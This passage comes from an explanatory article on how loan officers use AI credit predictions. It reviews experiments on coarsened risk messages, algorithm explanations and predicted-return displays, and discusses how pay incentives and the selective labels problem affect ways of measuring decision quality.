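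In another reanalysis, of an experiment on predicting re-arrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss than those who saw it immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking loan officers for a first judgment might therefore correct how often they follow the AI without helping them choose when to follow it.

The ideal person's score is hard to calculate when every file is different. Guo and colleagues' main estimates treat each case as one of a kind, so the ideal person effectively knows in hindsight which source was right. In the example, she would be right on all 40 disputed applications and score 96 instead of 90. Guo and colleagues reached similar conclusions after grouping similar cases, which avoids this problem. The choice of method would matter a lot for loans, because a default is partly bad luck, and an officer shouldn't lose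 marks for failing to predict bad luck.

### Loans that nobody made

Scoring Ana and Ben required knowing how all 100 applicants would have repaid. A lender learns this only for the applicants it approves, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. This problem affects some measures of quality much more than others.

In a hypothetical example, three officers each assess the same 200 applicants, 100 men and 100 women. In each group, 80 would repay and 20 would default. As in the earlier examples, a repaid loan earns the lender $1,200 and a default costs it $6,000.

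| | Cautious officer | Lenient officer | Even-handed officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved borrowers who repay | 120 | 152 | 120 |
| Approved borrowers who default | 6 | 22 | 8 |
| Default rate on approved loans | 4.8% | 12.6% | 6.3% |
| Correct decisions, all 200 applicants | 77% | 85% | 76% |
| Lender's profit | $108,000 | $50,400 | $96,000 |
| Share of creditworthy men approved | 87.5% | 97.5% | 75% |
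| Share of creditworthy women approved | 62.5% | 92.5% | 75% |

The lenient officer is the most accurate, the cautious one earns the most, and the even-handed one treats creditworthy men and women most equally. The lenient officer does best on accuracy because rejecting a good borrower and approving a bad one count as equal errors, even though the second costs the lender five times as much. A study that pays and scores people for accuracy could therefore report an improvement that would lose a lender money.

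The lender's records let it calculate only the default rate and the profit. If it measured accuracy on approved loans alone, the cautious officer would score 95% and the lenient one 87%, even though the lenient officer is more accurate across all applications. The lender also couldn't tell that the cautious officer rejected 30 creditworthy women but only 10 creditworthy men.

The default rate is a poor measure even though the lender can observe it. An officer who approved only the ten safest applicants might have no defaults, and would earn the lender $12,000. Total profit is more useful, because a rejected application earns nothing whether or not the applicant would have repaid. If a lender assigns applications at random, it can compare officers, or two ways of paying them, by profit per application received. This requires a record of rejected applications, which the lender Chen and colleagues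 studied did not keep. The comparison does not show which rejections were mistakes.

To find those mistakes, a lender could approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. At a default risk of 30%, each loan loses $960 on average, so a sample of 50 would cost about $48,000. A cheaper method is to give more weight to approved borrowers who resemble the rejected applicants in the data. But if officers rejected people because of a bad impression in an interview, approved borrowers with the same data are probably safer than the rejected applicants, and the method will make the rejections look too harsh.

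Experiments usually avoid the problem by using old loans with known outcomes. These loans have already passed some lender's screening, so the results may not hold for weaker applicants.

### A yes or no instead of a risk score

In *Calibrated Coarsening*, Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025) used old loans from the multinational lender Home Credit to test whether loan specialists would decide better if they saw less of the AI's prediction. They recruited 149 people in the United States with an average of 12 years' experience as loan officers, underwriters or processors. Each participant saw a simplified application with the loan amount, income, age, time in the current job and credit scores, then estimated the chance of repayment and approved or rejected the loan.

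The specialists earned between $16 and $40 for taking part, plus $0.10 for every correct decision and a further bonus for accurate estimates. The $0.10 was the same for approving someone who had repaid on time and for rejecting someone who hadn't, so specialists would earn the most on average by approving anyone with more than a 50% chance of repaying. After ten practice decisions, each specialist judged ten loans under each of five conditions, in random order, with the same pay rule throughout.

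| What specialists saw besides the application | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.8% |
| The AI's exact probability of repayment | 69.8% |
| Whether that probability was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

Approving everybody would have been right 66% of the time, and following the AI would have been right 82% of the time. The exact probability gave no statistically significant improvement over having no AI. The yes-or-no message at 50% beat the exact probability by 4 percentage points, or by 2.9 points in a comparison that adjusts for the particular loans. Both differences are a little over two standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation but not a negligible one. Dreyfuss and Hoong had registered the prediction in advance, which makes the result more credible. The message closed about a third of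 the gap between the specialists' accuracy with the exact probability and the AI's own accuracy. (Their introduction puts the share at 40%.)

Showing people less information can help if they give the AI too little weight. Suppose a specialist thinks from the file that an applicant has a 35% chance of repaying, and the AI's figure is 60%. The AI has already used everything in the file, so she should adopt its figure and approve the loan. If she averages the two instead, she gets 47.5% and rejects it. But if she is told only that the AI's figure is above 50%, and that such applicants repay 80% of the time on average, she averages 35% and 80% to get 57.5% and approves.

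The message can also do harm. If her own estimate is 10% and the AI's is 95%, she would approve if she averaged the exact figures but reject if she averaged 10% and 80%. Whether the gains outweigh the losses depends on how often each case occurs and where the lender sets the threshold. The messages at 30% and 70% were about as useful as no AI.

The bonus led most of the specialists to use the right cut-off. They approved applicants when they estimated the chance of repayment at more than 50% and rejected the others, as the pay rule implied. Most of the specialists' mistakes came from estimates that gave too little weight to the AI's prediction. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists also underweight AI predictions, and that they treat those predictions as independent of their own information even where the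 two overlap.

The specialists also responded very differently to the same pay. Men and women were about equally accurate without the AI, but men's accuracy improved nearly four times as much with it. People with less experience improved more than veterans. At the end, when participants could choose their form of help, 35 of the 149 chose no AI, 45 a yes-or-no message and 69 the exact probability.

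Those who chose the yes-or-no message would have given up 3.8 cents of each 10-cent bonus to have it, much more than it was likely to earn them. An improvement of 6 percentage points over having no AI is worth 0.6 cents per decision, and even following the AI every time would have added only about 1.4 cents. They may have overestimated how much the message would help, or been paying to avoid effort. They spent about 43 seconds on each application with the message at 50%, roughly 3 seconds less than with the exact probability.

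Two things limit what a lender can take from the experiment. First, the specialists had no information about the applicants that the AI lacked, so discounting its prediction was always a mistake. An officer who has interviewed the applicant may have good reason to discount it. Second, Dreyfuss and Hoong mention a fact-checking experiment with online participants in which simplified predictions were no better than exact ones.

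### Showing the algorithm's reasons

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment that tested giving loan evaluators more information. The evaluators worked with an algorithm and saw either limited or rich information about each applicant, with or without the algorithm's reasons. People and algorithm together made better decisions than either alone, though how much better depended on what the evaluators saw.

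Neither the abstract nor Lu's interview with Arizona State University mentions how the evaluators earned their pay. According to the interview, the algorithm was already very accurate, so following it was usually sensible. Seeing its reasons didn't make evaluators disagree with it much more often, but it helped them notice when those reasons were inconsistent, and the overrides that followed were more likely to be right. For example, an evaluator might see that the algorithm recommended rejecting an applicant while listing a steady income and a clean repayment record as the main factors.

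In Guo and colleagues' terms, the reasons seem to have reduced discrimination loss and left the level of reliance about the same. Wang, Zhang and Lu also found that simply judging differently from the algorithm led evaluators to disagree with it more but added no value. A lender that encouraged or paid officers to disagree in general might therefore get more overrides like Ben's.

According to Lu, evaluators rejected fewer creditworthy applicants without approving significantly more risky ones. This is more informative than a lower default rate, which an officer can achieve just by approving fewer people. Measuring this requires knowing or estimating how rejected applicants would have repaid.

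A companion study, *1 + 1 > 2?* (Lu and Zhang, 2025), reports similar conditions at an Asian microloan company. The company's default rate was nearly 12.8% before it used AI, according to W. P. Carey News' *Better together* (2025). In the experiment, some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and spending on games.

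| Who decided, using the larger set of facts | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators without AI | 10.6% |
| AI alone | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its explanations | 3.1% |

Lu and Zhang found that evaluators improved on the machine's decisions only when they had both the extra facts and the explanations. Lu suggests that a difficult task and a visible line of reasoning prompt people to think more carefully. Alternatively, an explanation may be useful only to someone who can check it. For example, an evaluator who sees that the AI relied on spending on games can do more with this if she can also see the applicant's shopping and phone records.

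The explanations also reduced a gender bias at the microloan company. The AI treated gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and evaluators who saw the explanations tended to correct for this. These corrections came with fewer defaults. People in Chan's experiment also departed from the AI's recommendation more often when they learned that race and gender had affected it, but doing so probably cost the lender money.

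These figures cover only approved loans, and *Better together* doesn't report how many applicants each group approved. If evaluators with explanations approved fewer people, some of the fall from 5.2% to 3.1% could reflect caution. The two studies also share two authors and much of their design, so they may not be independent evidence.

### Predicted profits and losses

A lender could also show officers what each decision would probably earn. Jakubik and colleagues tested this in a pilot with 121 people from Prolific, who didn't need lending experience. Participants judged applications from Lending Club, a company that let individuals lend money to each other. They saw six facts about each loan and the AI's recommendation to lend or not. One group saw nothing else, another saw the predicted dollar return from each option, and a third saw how much weight the AI generally gave each fact.

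Everyone earned $1.50 plus $0.04 for each correct decision. After three practice loans with feedback, they judged 12 more. The AI was right about eight of these, but it recommended two bad loans and advised against two good ones.

Jakubik and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people followed. Overreliance was 62.0% without an explanation, 62.5% with the weights, and 70.9% with the predicted dollar returns. The 9-point increase could easily be due to chance in such a small study (*p* = 0.14).

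Accuracy hardly changed, at 65.9% without an explanation and 65.5% with the dollar figures. People who saw the dollar figures followed more of the wrong recommendations, but they also followed more of the right ones (about 84%, compared with 80%). There were twice as many right recommendations as wrong ones, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. A lender that tracked only overreliance would have concluded that the dollar figures made decisions worse.

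No group was noticeably more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 66.7% of the time. Participants had some skill, since they overrode 35% of its wrong recommendations and only 18% of its right ones. If they had overridden it equally often but at random, they would have been correct about 59% of the time. But they weren't selective enough for their overrides to raise accuracy above the AI's.

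Most of the extra reliance came from loans with a negative predicted return. Participants followed the AI's recommendation on 81% of these loans when they saw the dollar figures, compared with 71% without an explanation (*p* = 0.08 across all three groups). A wrong decision cost a participant the same 4 cents whether it lost the lender money or turned away a good borrower, so if the effect is real, it came from the display rather than from their pay. For a loan officer who already pays a penalty for defaults, seeing a predicted loss could add to any excess caution the penalty causes.

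Nobody can observe what a borrower would have done under the decision the lender didn't make, so Jakubik and colleagues used a model to estimate it in the pilot and counted the option with the better estimated return as correct. "Overreliance" in this study therefore means following the AI when these estimates favored the other option, and the estimates could be wrong.

### What this means for pay

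Dreyfuss and Hoong's specialists made better decisions when given a simpler message, even though they still earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Weak incentives therefore can't have been the only thing holding them back. They already used the 50% cut-off that their pay implied, and paying them more for each correct decision wouldn't have changed it. They also wouldn't have learned from higher pay how much weight to give the AI.

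The message saved time, so part of its advantage may be that it required less effort from people who had little reason to make any. If so, a bigger bonus could still have led them to study the exact probability more carefully and get some of the same benefit. But while a bonus might make a loan officer look harder, it can't make her absorb hundreds of variables. In Liu's study of a Chinese lender, *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, officers used the most noticeable items in a file, such as a jump in cash flow, to decide where to look for soft information.

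Whether better presentation helps also depends on how well the officer's pay matches the lender's interests. An officer who earns $50 for every approval has no financial reason to consider the AI's message. If pay is only partly aligned, a simplified message could make decisions worse. An officer who earns $50 for a repaid loan and loses $50 for a default will accept any default risk below 50%. If she sees exact predictions, she approves too many loans for a lender whose cut-off is 16.7%, but she rejects an applicant with a 70% risk. If the lender instead tells her only whether each applicant's risk is above 16.7%, and applicants above that cut-off have an average risk of 35%, she has a reason to approve all of them, including the one at 70%. Dreyfuss and Hoong assume in their analysis that the lender and the officer want the same outcome, and they note that an officer with different interests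 might respond strategically.

Comparing lenders that already differ in pay and presentation wouldn't separate their effects. Costello and colleagues point out that lenders that rely on personal relationships with borrowers also adopt pay packages and working norms that suit the use of discretion. Lu is studying incentive contracts for people working with AI, and his *Research Paper Map* lists the study as "in analysis".

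A direct test would vary both at once, for example by giving specialists either the exact probability or the yes-or-no message, and paying them either 10 cents or $1 for a correct decision. If the message's 4-point advantage disappeared at $1, lack of effort would be the likely explanation for the mistakes at 10 cents. If it remained, the specialists were probably misjudging how much weight to give the AI, and more money wouldn't fix that. The experiment would need roughly 4,000 decisions in each of the four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting that the advantage had disappeared, compared with the 1,490 that Dreyfuss and Hoong collected in each condition.
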